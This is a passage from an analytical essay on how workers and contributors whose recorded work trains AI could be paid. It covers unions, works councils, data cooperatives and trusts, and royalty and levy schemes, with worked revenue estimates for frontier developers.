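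Performers may also have some bargaining power because a label that owns a recording may not own every right in the performance. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), from an artists' advocacy blog, argues that a copyright licence doesn't include the performer's right of publicity. This helps a singer with a recognisable voice much more than a violinist in the back row. According to Complete Music Update, the major labels say they will ask artists before allowing voice clones and mash-ups, but appear to plan to include everyone's recordings in general training by default.

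SAG-AFTRA's contract with the same labels, which includes AI protections for singers, expires on December 31, 2026 (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). Two unions could therefore be pressing the labels at once, which may help the musicians.

### Money, jobs and notice

French journalists have already won what the AFM wants. *Le Monde* gives its journalists a quarter of its income from AI licences, including its 2024 deal with OpenAI. A 2019 French law let press publishers charge online services for using their articles and entitled journalists to a fair share of the proceeds, so their representatives only had to negotiate the size of that share. But the journalists get it only when *Le Monde* sells a licence, so they would get nothing from a system that the paper trained on its own archive and used only in-house.

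American screenwriters have won the right to be told about some uses of AI, but no guaranteed payment for training. The Writers Guild's 2023 contract preserved its right to argue that training on members' scripts is illegal or a breach of contract. Like the musicians, though, the guild may have to ask a court to set the payment.

Advance notice helps workers more when a union can enforce it. In 2025 an arbitrator found that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union by launching AI products without the 60 days' notice it had promised. The case was about using AI, not training it, but a similar clause could give recorded workers time to bargain before a company copies their files.

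Call-centre staff in Australia saved their jobs through a similar duty to consult. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying an AI voice system had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal and said calls were rising. In August the bank admitted its mistake and let the staff stay, but they won no claim on recordings of their calls.

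British screen actors have tried to secure protections before the recordings are made. In December 2025 their union, Equity, asked members in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win AI protections, and 99 percent of those who voted said yes. The ballot was only a test of opinion. Producers need an actor's cooperation to make a scan, so refusing would give actors bargaining power that a strike over old films would not.

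Unions may also be unable to make employers bargain over payments to former workers, which matters in a business with high turnover. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers need not bargain over the benefits of retired workers, because they are no longer employees. A union of support agents could ask for payments to former colleagues whose calls trained the AI, like those the AFM's clause provides for retired players, but the employer could probably refuse to discuss them.

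### A veto over the camera

A *works council* is a group that employees elect to represent them inside their company, separately from any union. German employers cannot introduce a technical system that can monitor staff until the works council agrees or a conciliation board settles the matter. The employer pays the council's costs and, since 2021, must also pay for an expert when the council needs to assess an AI system.

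This rule applies well to recorded skill, because almost anything that records how people work can also monitor them. A Hamburg labour court set a limit on the rule in January 2024, when a works council wanted to block guidelines that let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court ruled that the council had no veto because the employer could not see what staff typed and so was not monitoring them. A council would easily win a case over software like Meta's, which logs every click for the company, but Meta installed it only on the computers of its US employees.

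French works councils have a right to be consulted but no veto, and courts enforce that right. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools it had started testing before the consultation was over. The company could go ahead once the consultation ended.

A works council can win limits on what the company records, deletion dates and perhaps a promise not to train AI on the recordings. It is less likely to win payment for them, because German law generally keeps councils from settling pay that unions normally negotiate. A council also answers to current staff, who may accept a deal that guarantees their own jobs but lets the company sell the resulting AI to firms elsewhere.

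### Is data a kind of labour?

People who supply data outside a job have no union or council to bargain for them. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2018) argues that a few internet platforms are nearly the only buyers of users' data, so they can pay with free services and keep the rest of the value. The paper proposes "data labor unions" that would bargain for a proper price.

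The best-known difficulty is that one person's data is worth almost nothing. In *Is Data Labor?*, the business ethicist Jonker puts the marginal value of a single user's data "very close to zero" and concludes that users cannot credibly threaten to leave. Jonker uses this as an argument for treating data as labour. Labour law protects workers because nearly everyone has to sell their labour, a large employer can manage without any one of them, and the job's terms are open-ended enough to invite abuse. Users are in much the same position with platforms, so Jonker recommends similar remedies. People resist calling data labour because they think of work as something that takes effort and matters in a person's life, and scrolling through photos does neither, but those are not the reasons labour law protects workers.

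The comparison is persuasive about why users need to act together, but weaker about whether doing so would work. A factory loses a day's output for each worker who stays at home, while a platform that loses a few users' data may notice no difference. When Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated "data strikes" against a recommendation system in 2019, a strike by 30 percent of users wiped out about half of the benefit of personalised recommendations. The same action did less damage as the dataset grew. The economist David Levine replied "If only" in his review of a book that imagined a data union threatening Facebook or Google with a strike.

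Recorded employees are better placed than internet users to bargain over their data. They produce it in a job, so labour law already lets them organise, and a company's archive is small enough that a group refusing to be recorded would matter. If 30 of 100 support agents refused, the company would notice the missing data, especially if the 30 included everyone who handles billing disputes. But the company might discipline them, which a platform can't do to its users.

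Jonker also explains that individual ownership would not be enough, because without an organisation to coordinate them, most owners would sign their rights away and end up where they started. Besides members, a data union would need legal backing, including a right to make companies delete data and a ban on further use of models trained on that data. Activists founded a data union in the Netherlands in 2018, but no data union has forced a major platform to pay.

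### Why data cooperatives stay small

A *data cooperative* is a member-owned organisation that holds its members' data and decides how it may be used or sold. MIDATA, which Swiss researchers helped found in 2015, lets people store their health data and choose which research projects may use it. Members don't earn money from this, and the cooperative puts any surplus back into its work.

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of ride-hail and delivery drivers, used an app to collect members' trip and earnings records. Drivers could see which hours paid best, and the cooperative sold combined findings to city agencies that wanted to understand traffic. It is hard for such a business to cover its costs. If 1,000 drivers joined and cities paid $60,000 a year for reports, the cooperative would take in $60 per driver, and a single analyst would use up the whole sum.

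Growth doesn't solve this, because the biggest potential buyers don't need the data. Uber already has a record of every trip its drivers make for it, so a cooperative that refuses to sell to Uber withholds nothing Uber lacks. A city agency has no such records and might pay, but it wants a few reports a year, not a licence worth millions. Similarly, a cooperative of support agents could collect members' accounts of their work, but the employer would still have the recorded calls.

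A legal right to copies of their own records would help workers a little. In April 2023 a Dutch appeal court ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to give drivers more of the data the companies held on them, in cases supported by Worker Info Exchange, a British group that helps gig workers obtain their records. Drivers could then pool the copies and check their pay, but they couldn't stop the companies from using the originals.

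READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Austria and founded in 2019, has more than 200 members, mostly archives, libraries and scholars. They own Transkribus, a system that learns to read old handwriting from transcriptions that people supply. The cooperative earns money by selling use of the system, not the data. The people who train the AI also want to use it, so they benefit even if they aren't paid. A group of claims handlers could in principle do the same and license their own claims system to insurers, but they would need money to build it and would be competing with software companies that have much more.

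Home recordings for robot training may suit a cooperative best. The housewife in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes has the only copy until she uploads it. A cooperative could keep the resale rights, as Karya does for its speech recordings, and pay its staff from a 5 percent levy on sales. If it sold 10,000 hours a month at $2 an hour, the levy would raise $1,000 a month. But if the cooperative raised its price to $3, the buyer could recruit in the next city, where the footage would be much the same.

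### Trustees for an archive

A *data trust* puts independent trustees in charge of a body of data and legally requires them to act for the people the data describes. Jonker points out that a trust represents the data, whereas a union represents people in a continuing relationship with a company. That makes a trust a poor choice for bargaining over next year's recordings.

A trust could work well for an archive like Spirit Airlines' emails. The airline has closed, so the collection won't grow, and the people who wrote the messages have moved to other jobs. Lawmakers could require a bankrupt company to pass such an archive to trustees, who would decide whether to license it and on what terms. If the archive sold for the same $10 million, setting aside 5 percent for administration would give the trustees $500,000 to find former staff. Creditors would object, because any money paid to the staff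 would leave less to repay them.

Trusts need the same legal backing as data unions. Trustees can refuse a licence, but if the buyer already has a copy, the refusal has no effect until a court enforces it. Workers can't vote out a trustee who sells too cheaply unless the trust's founders gave them that power.

### When the coalition includes the employer

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want bargaining on a much larger scale. They argue that in a competitive market, prices fall towards the cost of producing one more unit, which for information is almost nothing. Authors and researchers have therefore always needed something to keep the price up, such as copyright, secrecy or public funding. AI weakens these supports because it can extract the useful part of a text without copying its protected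 wording. The gains then go to whoever has the capital to act on the information, and people have less reason to produce it.

They propose a third option for information, between keeping it private and putting it on the open web. Trusted representatives would hold it for large groups of producers and release it to AI companies on negotiated terms. Industries would form joint ventures and block the other routes by which developers get the same material for free. Researchers would build better tools for estimating what data is worth, so that negotiators could recognise a good offer.

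The economic reasoning is sound, and it matches what Cullen and colleagues found for workers who sell alone. The proposal is less convincing about whom the representatives would serve. The published version of the paper, by Vincent and colleagues, lists small and medium-sized producers such as journalists, news organisations, researchers and creative professionals. A journalist and a news organisation may want the same thing from OpenAI, but they have opposing interests in how the payment is divided. The record labels also sued Suno in the name of human artists, and the session players are now suing two of those labels. A coalition that admits employers would need a rule for passing the money on to workers, like *Le Monde*'s 25 percent, before it negotiated.

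Coalitions without an employer have the opposite problem. Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026) reports that 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers signed an open letter in June 2026 asking labels and publishers for consent, fair pay and openness about AI deals. The organisations agree on what they want, but no label has to negotiate with them.

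### Contractors who may not agree on a price

Many people who produce training data, from people who film kitchen work to professionals who grade AI answers, are independent contractors. American competition law treats them as small businesses, and small businesses that agree on a price can be guilty of price-fixing. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who worked as contractors defending poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that their boycott was illegal.

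Vincent and colleagues therefore think legal uncertainty may be the most basic obstacle, and they want competition authorities to declare joint bargaining over data lawful. They add that American states may be able to help, because federal law tolerates some joint pricing that a state authorises and supervises. Massachusetts voters approved such an arrangement for ride-hail drivers in 2024. The European Commission has been more permissive since 2022, when it said it would not act against collective agreements by self-employed people who work alone and have little bargaining power.

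A cooperative might also avoid the problem by selling something that no member could sell alone. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat ASCAP's and BMI's blanket music licences as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because access to a whole catalogue was a different product from one song. Ten thousand hours of kitchen video from 1,000 homes might also count as a different product, but a bare agreement not to film for less than $3 an hour would not.

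Vincent and colleagues concede that workers' cartels can do harm too. The risk seems small when the workers earn $2 an hour. It would be more serious if one body controlled, say, all recordings of surgeons and kept hospitals from getting a useful tool.

### Many countries and a few stars

A support company may have agents in Manila, Bengaluru and Ohio who answer the same questions. If the Ohio agents supply a tenth of the calls, their union can withhold only a tenth of the training data, which will hardly affect the system. For a refusal to matter, their colleagues abroad would have to join it. The call-centre company TP, then called Teleperformance, signed an agreement with UNI Global Union in 2022 that commits it to respecting the right to organise across a workforce of more than 400,000. The agreement helps unions organise at many of its sites, though bargaining over recordings would be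 a much bigger step. Agents who work in a language spoken in only one country have more leverage, because a company that wants to automate calls in Danish, for example, can't get the recordings it needs from Manila.

Members whose skill is worth most may not want a common price. In the earlier example with a star worker, only an unequal split, such as 84 for her and 58 for each colleague, left everyone better off. Entertainment unions have long set minimum rates for everybody and let well-known performers negotiate more for themselves, which could produce such a split. A union of support agents could set 58 as the minimum and reserve the other 26 for the worker whose calls the AI mostly copied. The members would need to agree on who that is, preferably before anyone is paid.

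Minimum rates don't help people outside the contract. *We Need a Union*, a petition by critics of the AFM, says that musicians who release their own songs through services such as DistroKid have never had basic union protection. An AI company that can't reach a deal with the union could license these musicians' recordings instead.

### Employers who buy recordings elsewhere

Almost every employer can buy recordings, or a finished system, elsewhere, so a union that bargains only over its own members' recordings can lose both the fee and the jobs.

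A union would do better to bargain over automation itself, whatever data the system learned from. An employer could agree to a payment for every call that AI answered without a person, modeled on the container royalty. Some versions of this are legally risky in the United States, because unions generally may not make an employer promise to stop buying from other companies. But they may protect work that their own members do. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the East Coast dockworkers' rules on packing containers as a way to protect members' work, even though most of that work had moved inland to warehouses whose workers the union did not represent.

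## What would each scheme pay at the scale of a frontier model?

A union can charge for the calls that AI answers only at the companies it bargains with. Many of those companies rent their AI from a *frontier developer*, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier developers collect far more money than any call centre, and most proposals for royalties and dividends would charge them. One formula gives the result:

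payout per unit = (share of revenue × revenue) ÷ number of units

A scheme could pay by the word of training text, by the hour of recording or by the person. If a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue paid out 5 percent, the pool would be $2.5 billion a year. Divided over 10 trillion words, that is $0.00025 a word, or $17.50 a year for a 70,000-word novel. Divided equally among a billion people, it is $2.50 each a year, and among a million recorded workers, $2,500 each.

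This covers three of the four families of schemes. A collective licence sets the share of revenue, a royalty pool sets the units by which the money is divided, and a data dividend counts every resident as one unit. A counterfactual-labour baseline starts instead from what people would have earned. If companies using this developer's model replace 100,000 workers who earned $50,000 each, paying them half their old wages also costs $2.5 billion a year.

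| Who shares the $2.5 billion | Each person gets per year | The 100,000 replaced workers get in all |
|---|---|---|
| Only the replaced workers | $25,000 | $2.5 billion |
| A million recorded workers, including all those replaced | $2,500 | $250 million |
| 340 million US residents | $7.35 | $735,000 |
| A billion people | $2.50 | $250,000 |

### Revenue and training text in late 2026

OpenAI's real revenue is close to the round number. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). It took in $10 billion from July to September, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

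The size of a royalty depends heavily on how the licence defines revenue. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion. A 5% royalty on that would be nearly $3.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion. The royalty would be better based on money received over the past year, which an auditor can check.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now larger, with annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

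Neither company publishes the size of its training text. The best public figures come from 2024, when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion. At about three-quarters of a word per token, each total is roughly 11 trillion words.

Nobody has counted recorded workers either, so a million is a guess. It is probably low, since three call-centre companies the size of TP would employ more than that.

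| 5 percent charge | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $50 billion | $81 billion |
| Yearly pool | $2.5 billion | $4.05 billion |
| One novel, if the model learned from 11 trillion words | $16 | $26 |
| One of a million recorded workers | $2,500 | $4,050 |
| One US resident | $7.35 | $11.91 |

If both companies had trained on the novel, its author would get about $42 a year. But the corpus may have grown a lot since 2024. If it had kept doubling every eight months for two more years, it would hold 88 trillion words, and OpenAI's payment for the novel would drop to about $2. There probably isn't enough public text for it to have grown that fast, but the author would have no way to check how much it has grown.

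### What developers already pay for human work

Existing licences for archived text cost much less than 5 percent of revenue. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean survey of data prices, lists an estimated $70 million a year from OpenAI to Reddit and up to $250 million over five years to News Corp. Together that is about $120 million a year, or 0.24 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. A 5 percent charge would raise about 20 times as much.

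Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit brought by authors. At $42 a year, a novelist would need 71 years to collect $3,000. But the settlement was over copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The $3,000 is therefore a poor guide to the price of a training licence.

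Developers pay much more for new work than for old text. Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires professionals to write model answers for AI and grade its output. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Sacra estimates that customers were paying Mercor $3 billion a year by the end of October. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. At that share, they would now receive about $2 billion a year. That is nearly as much as a 5 percent charge on OpenAI would raise, and far fewer people would share it.

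These contractors are hired trainers, and employees whose work is recorded get none of this money. The average contractor earns $133 a day, which is less than two hours' pay at $75 an hour, the bottom of the range Mercor quotes for expert judgment. Many contractors must therefore be working short hours or for lower rates.

Human-made data still costs little compared with computing. Mercor earned about 91 percent of its $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $560 million, from developers of general-purpose models, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Over the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If Mercor had charged twice as much, all these developers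 together would have paid an extra amount equal to about 6 percent of Anthropic's bill. Total spending on human data is higher because Mercor has competitors, including Scale AI and Surge AI, but nobody has published a total.

### The bill at replacement cost

At the $3.85 an hour that Kandpal and Raffel assumed, paying people to write 11 trillion words again would cost about $23.5 billion. That is 47 percent of a year's revenue for OpenAI and 29 percent for Anthropic. A developer would pay this once, whereas it would pay a royalty every year. At that revenue, a 5 percent royalty from OpenAI would take more than nine years to reach the same total.

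The wage matters most in this calculation. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that wage, the same 11 trillion words would cost $2.4 trillion, almost 19 times the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That rate is unrealistic for the whole corpus because most of the web is not legal advice, but any single wage would overpay for some text and underpay for the rest.

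The method works better for a small, specialised set of records. Paying lawyers $400 an hour for 100,000 hours of recorded work would cost $40 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's revenue. For physical work, Lee cites a supplier's estimate that collecting motion data for humanoid robots costs $80 to $150 an hour. The housewife in Chennai who films herself slicing mangoes earns a little over $2. Her video is cheaper to make than data from robot equipment, but the comparison suggests that buyers could afford to pay her several times as much.

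### Changing the share, the payees and the costs

A larger share of revenue raises every payment in proportion, but the cost of paying each person does not shrink with the payment, so it matters most for the largest groups. The next table starts with OpenAI's $50 billion and subtracts $3 a person for keeping an address and bank details up to date, as in the earlier example of a royalty pool. It includes the five million experts in Mercor's network, a figure given by the company's chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

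| Who gets paid | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million recorded workers | $497 | $2,497 | $4,997 | $14,997 |
| 5 million experts | $97 | $497 | $997 | $2,997 |
| 340 million US residents | Nothing | $4.35 | $11.71 | $41.12 |
| 1 billion people | Nothing | Nothing | $2 | $12 |

Running a billion accounts at $3 each would cost $3 billion, more than the whole 5 percent pool. A government could pay its residents more cheaply through the tax system, but no tax system covers a billion people in many countries. For small groups, the administrative cost barely matters, but the size of each payment depends heavily on who counts as a member. Mercor's network has five million people, but only about 30,000 work at any time. Sharing the 5 percent pool among those 30,000 would give each about $83,000.

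A modest charge would not raise enough to pay every American the $200 a year that Raghavan and Schneier hoped for. That would cost $68 billion a year, about half the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A charge on developers is even weaker as compensation for lost work. Stevens's study of Ramp customers suggested that AI developers collect between 3 and 30 cents of each dollar that freelancers lose. The companies that used to hire the freelancers keep most of the saving. A 5 percent charge on the developers' share would therefore replace between 0.15 and 1.5 percent of the freelancers' lost income, even if they received all of it. To pay replaced workers properly out of developers' revenue, a scheme would need to draw on sales that replaced nobody, such as a student's chatbot subscription.

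### Could the developers pay?

OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and $13.07 billion in revenue in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). It was still far from profitable this autumn, despite much higher sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). A charge on profits would therefore raise nothing from OpenAI, and a charge on revenue would add to its losses.

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some costs, was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale documents. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.85 billion for the quarter. A charge of 5 percent of revenue would have taken $840 million, or 45 percent of that profit.

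The charge is still small next to the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Josh You's estimate in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Developers could also pass the charge on to customers. To keep the same income after a 5 percent charge, a developer would need to raise prices by 5.3 percent. After a 30 percent charge like the one GEMA asks of music generators, it would need to raise them by 43 percent, and many customers would look elsewhere.

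Developers might instead try to shrink the revenue that the charge applies to. If a company sells office software with built-in AI for $100 a year and says that the AI accounts for $10, a 5 percent charge would bring in 50 cents on the AI, compared with $5 on the whole product. The AI in Google's search engine and phones has no obvious price of its own. A fee for each call or word doesn't depend on the company's accounts, but it takes the same amount from a ten-cent call as from a ten-dollar one, so it falls hardest on cheap uses.

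### Records without names

The $2,500 payment assumes all one million workers can be found. Suppose employers stripped the names from 600,000 people's records before selling them. The pool would owe those people $1.5 billion a year but could not deliver it. If the rules let the other 400,000 share the unclaimed money, each would get $6,250, and they would have a financial interest in the rest not being found.

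Hired trainers are easier to find because somebody already pays them, but they may not know which developer uses their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer, given the name Katya, who lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT and was hired by Mercor to write questions and ideal answers for a chatbot. Her managers called the developer "the client" and never named it. Mercor cancelled the project within days of her start.

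A royalty could still reach Katya through Mercor, which knows who she is and who the client is. But she could not check whether the client had paid, or complain if it hadn't. A licence would have to require companies like Mercor to report each sale to a collecting society, with the buyer's name and a number for each contributor. That would cost little, because their payroll records and invoices already contain this information. Employers would have to keep a similar list of recorded employees, and few have any reason to do so voluntarily.

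### Training without new recordings

Developers can reduce what they owe by training on AI-written text. If a licence divided a fixed pool of money across all the training text, a developer with 11 trillion human words could add 33 trillion words of its own model's output and cut the human contributors' share to a quarter. To prevent this, the rule would have to count only human records.

A developer that never touches the records is harder to deal with. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model learned from 100 support agents, the new one can pick up some of their habits without training on any of their calls. A licence could cover models trained on a licensed model's output, but an auditor would find it very hard to prove where the answers in a training set came from.

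A charge on all AI revenue, whatever the training data, would close both gaps. It would also weaken the argument for paying the recorded workers in particular, because a developer would owe the same amount whether or not it used their recordings. The charge would be a tax, and those workers would have no better claim to the proceeds than anyone else.

Simulated work raises the same problem. A developer can build a copy of an office program, set an AI a task in it and let it practise until it succeeds. This year Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some areas, according to 茄子.

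But people still define success. A computer can check whether code runs, but it has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay professionals to write detailed standards for good work, according to 凤凰网. If a lawyer spends ten hours on one standard at $400 an hour and a model practises against it a million times, her pay comes to 0.4 cents per attempt. An hourly royalty would give her very little for that much use. A share of revenue for a fixed period would suit her better.

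Spending in 2026 suggests that developers still need people. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion ten months later. That is almost a fourfold rise, about as much as Anthropic's computing costs grow in a year. Mercor may have taken some of this business from competitors, so the whole market may have grown more slowly.

It is also unclear how long the demand will last. Mercor expects model developers to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030 because it plans to sell more to other companies, though the developers' purchases could still rise in dollars. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale documents as a plan to have AI do more of the work of improving AI, which would reduce the need for human teachers if it succeeded. If that need falls, workers have more bargaining power now than they will later, and a scheme that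 pays only for future recordings could stop paying them.

### One recording, several models

A developer can use the same recording for every model it trains. Suppose it pays a lawyer $400 for an hour's work and uses the recording in six models over three years. It pays her about $67 per model. Under a licence that paid $400 per model, she would earn $2,400.

The developer could avoid most of that by using her work in one model and training the next on that model's answers, which would carry over her skill without the file. It could also keep training the same model and claim that it had never started a new one. A licence could instead run for a fixed term, such as three years' share of revenue from everything the developer sells, however many models it releases. That is simpler to check, but a recording may stay useful after the term ends, as the pre-1960 films did after the actors' buyout.

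The difficulty with a royalty pool is that new contributors dilute the shares of earlier ones. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. If the hours in the pool quadrupled in that year, each hour would earn three-quarters of what it did the year before. If revenue then stopped growing and the hours quadrupled again, each hour would earn a quarter of the previous year's amount. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November, so a halt in growth is a real risk.

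One remedy is a separate pool for each year's recordings, with a share of revenue that falls on a set schedule. For example, people recorded in 2026 could receive 2 percent of revenue in the first year, 1 percent in the second and 0.5 percent in the third. If revenue were $50 billion a year and the pool covered a million workers, each would get $1,000, then $500, then $250. Workers would know roughly what to expect, and the largest payment would come early, when replaced workers need money.

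### Open models and developers abroad

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numerical settings that make up a model, so anyone can download and run the models. A developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to share. Foody expects more companies to train open models further for their own work, at a fraction of what a frontier developer spends.

A low royalty would probably push few employers towards open models. The support centre in the earlier example paid its AI developer $0.8 million a year. A 5 percent charge would add about $40,000, which would not pay for one American engineer to run an open model instead. A 30 percent charge would add $240,000, at which point switching starts to make sense. Freely available models therefore limit how high the royalty can go, as BMI's songs did for ASCAP in 1941.

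A charge on use would apply to companies that run open models, because the employer would owe it for each call the AI answered, wherever the model came from. The government would then have to collect from thousands of employers instead of a handful of developers. Call centres already count their calls, but a law firm that runs an open model on its own computers might not record how often it uses the model, and nobody outside the firm would know.

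Foreign developers could owe money on their sales in a country, as GEMA's terms already require of music services operating in Germany, but the charge wouldn't cover sales elsewhere. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and seek customers including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An American accountant could train a Chinese model that competes with accountants in Brazil, and no American charge would apply to the model's sales there.

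The government could instead tax sales of the data, since Mercor is in San Francisco whoever its customers are. A 10 percent levy on $3 billion of sales would raise $300 million. But it would make human work more expensive while leaving AI-written data untaxed, which would speed up the shift away from human contributors. It would also miss employers who train AI on their own staff's records without selling them.

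### When an employer adds its own staff's records

Foody distinguishes general knowledge of how people do a task from knowledge of how a particular company does it. A frontier model supplies much of the general knowledge. The company-specific knowledge usually comes from the company's own staff, through fine-tuning or a searchable archive of past cases.

A charge on the developer pays only for the general knowledge. When the support centre pays its developer $0.8 million, the 5 percent charge sends $40,000 to the pool, or 4 cents for each of a million recorded workers. The 100 agents whose calls taught the system this company's methods would together receive $4, if they were in the pool. The earlier tariff of 5 cents a call would give each of them $500.

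Both charges would therefore be needed, one on the developer for the general model and one on the employer for its own records. An employer can avoid its charge by buying a system that a competitor trained on its staff, or by having the frontier developer do the fine-tuning and calling the result a standard product. A rule that charges for every call answered by AI, whoever trained it, prevents this, but it also charges employers whose AI learned nothing from their workers.

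Developers can get company knowledge without buying recordings. Mercor uses employers' actual workflows to build AI tests for them, and Foody writes that what the company learns from frontier developers and from employers improves its work for both. He does not say in the blog post whether developers ever see an employer's material. A contract that banned only the sale of recordings would still allow that.

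### Scoring the schemes

The final table scores each scheme for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a million recorded workers and 100,000 replaced ones. A scheme is easy to measure if somebody can calculate the payment from existing records. It is easy to enforce if a developer or employer can't avoid paying by changing its training data, its country or its accounts. The last column covers whether people keep learning and sharing skills.

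A royalty on past recordings pays to train the next generation only if the rules set money aside for trainees. The $2.5 billion pool could cover a year's pay for 50,000 of them at $50,000 each. Without such a rule, a scheme affects the supply of skill only by encouraging people to record their work, hide it or stay in the job. The charge on wages replaced has the largest effect on jobs because it makes replacing people more expensive, but it may also discourage employers from recording anyone. A collective licence does the most to encourage workers to share their skills, provided that they can refuse as a group.

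| Scheme | Measurability | Enforceability | Money reaching replaced workers | Effect on the supply of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: replacement cost of data | Good for a set of commissioned records, poor for web text | Fair: the bill comes once, but developers can hide what they used | Low: it pays people for records, whether or not they lose work | Small: it rewards time spent, with no extra for quality |
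| Baseline: charge on wages replaced | Good in the first year, poor once the business grows | Fair: payrolls are easy to check, but new companies owe nothing | High: $25,000 a year each at half pay | Mixed: it keeps some people practising, but employers may record less |
| Collective licence | Fair: it needs a list of workers and a report of each training use | Fair with large developers and employers, poor with open or distilled models | Medium: about $2,500 a year for those recorded, nothing for the rest | Good if the group can refuse, since members have no reason to hide what they know |
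| Royalty pool | Good when split by hours, poor when split by influence | Fair: auditors can check revenue, but developers can relabel it | Medium: the same $2,500, with newcomers diluting it each year | Small: it rewards new recordings but can also reward filler |
| Data dividend | Good: it needs only revenue and a list of residents | Good at home, poor for free models | Very low: about $7 a year each | None |
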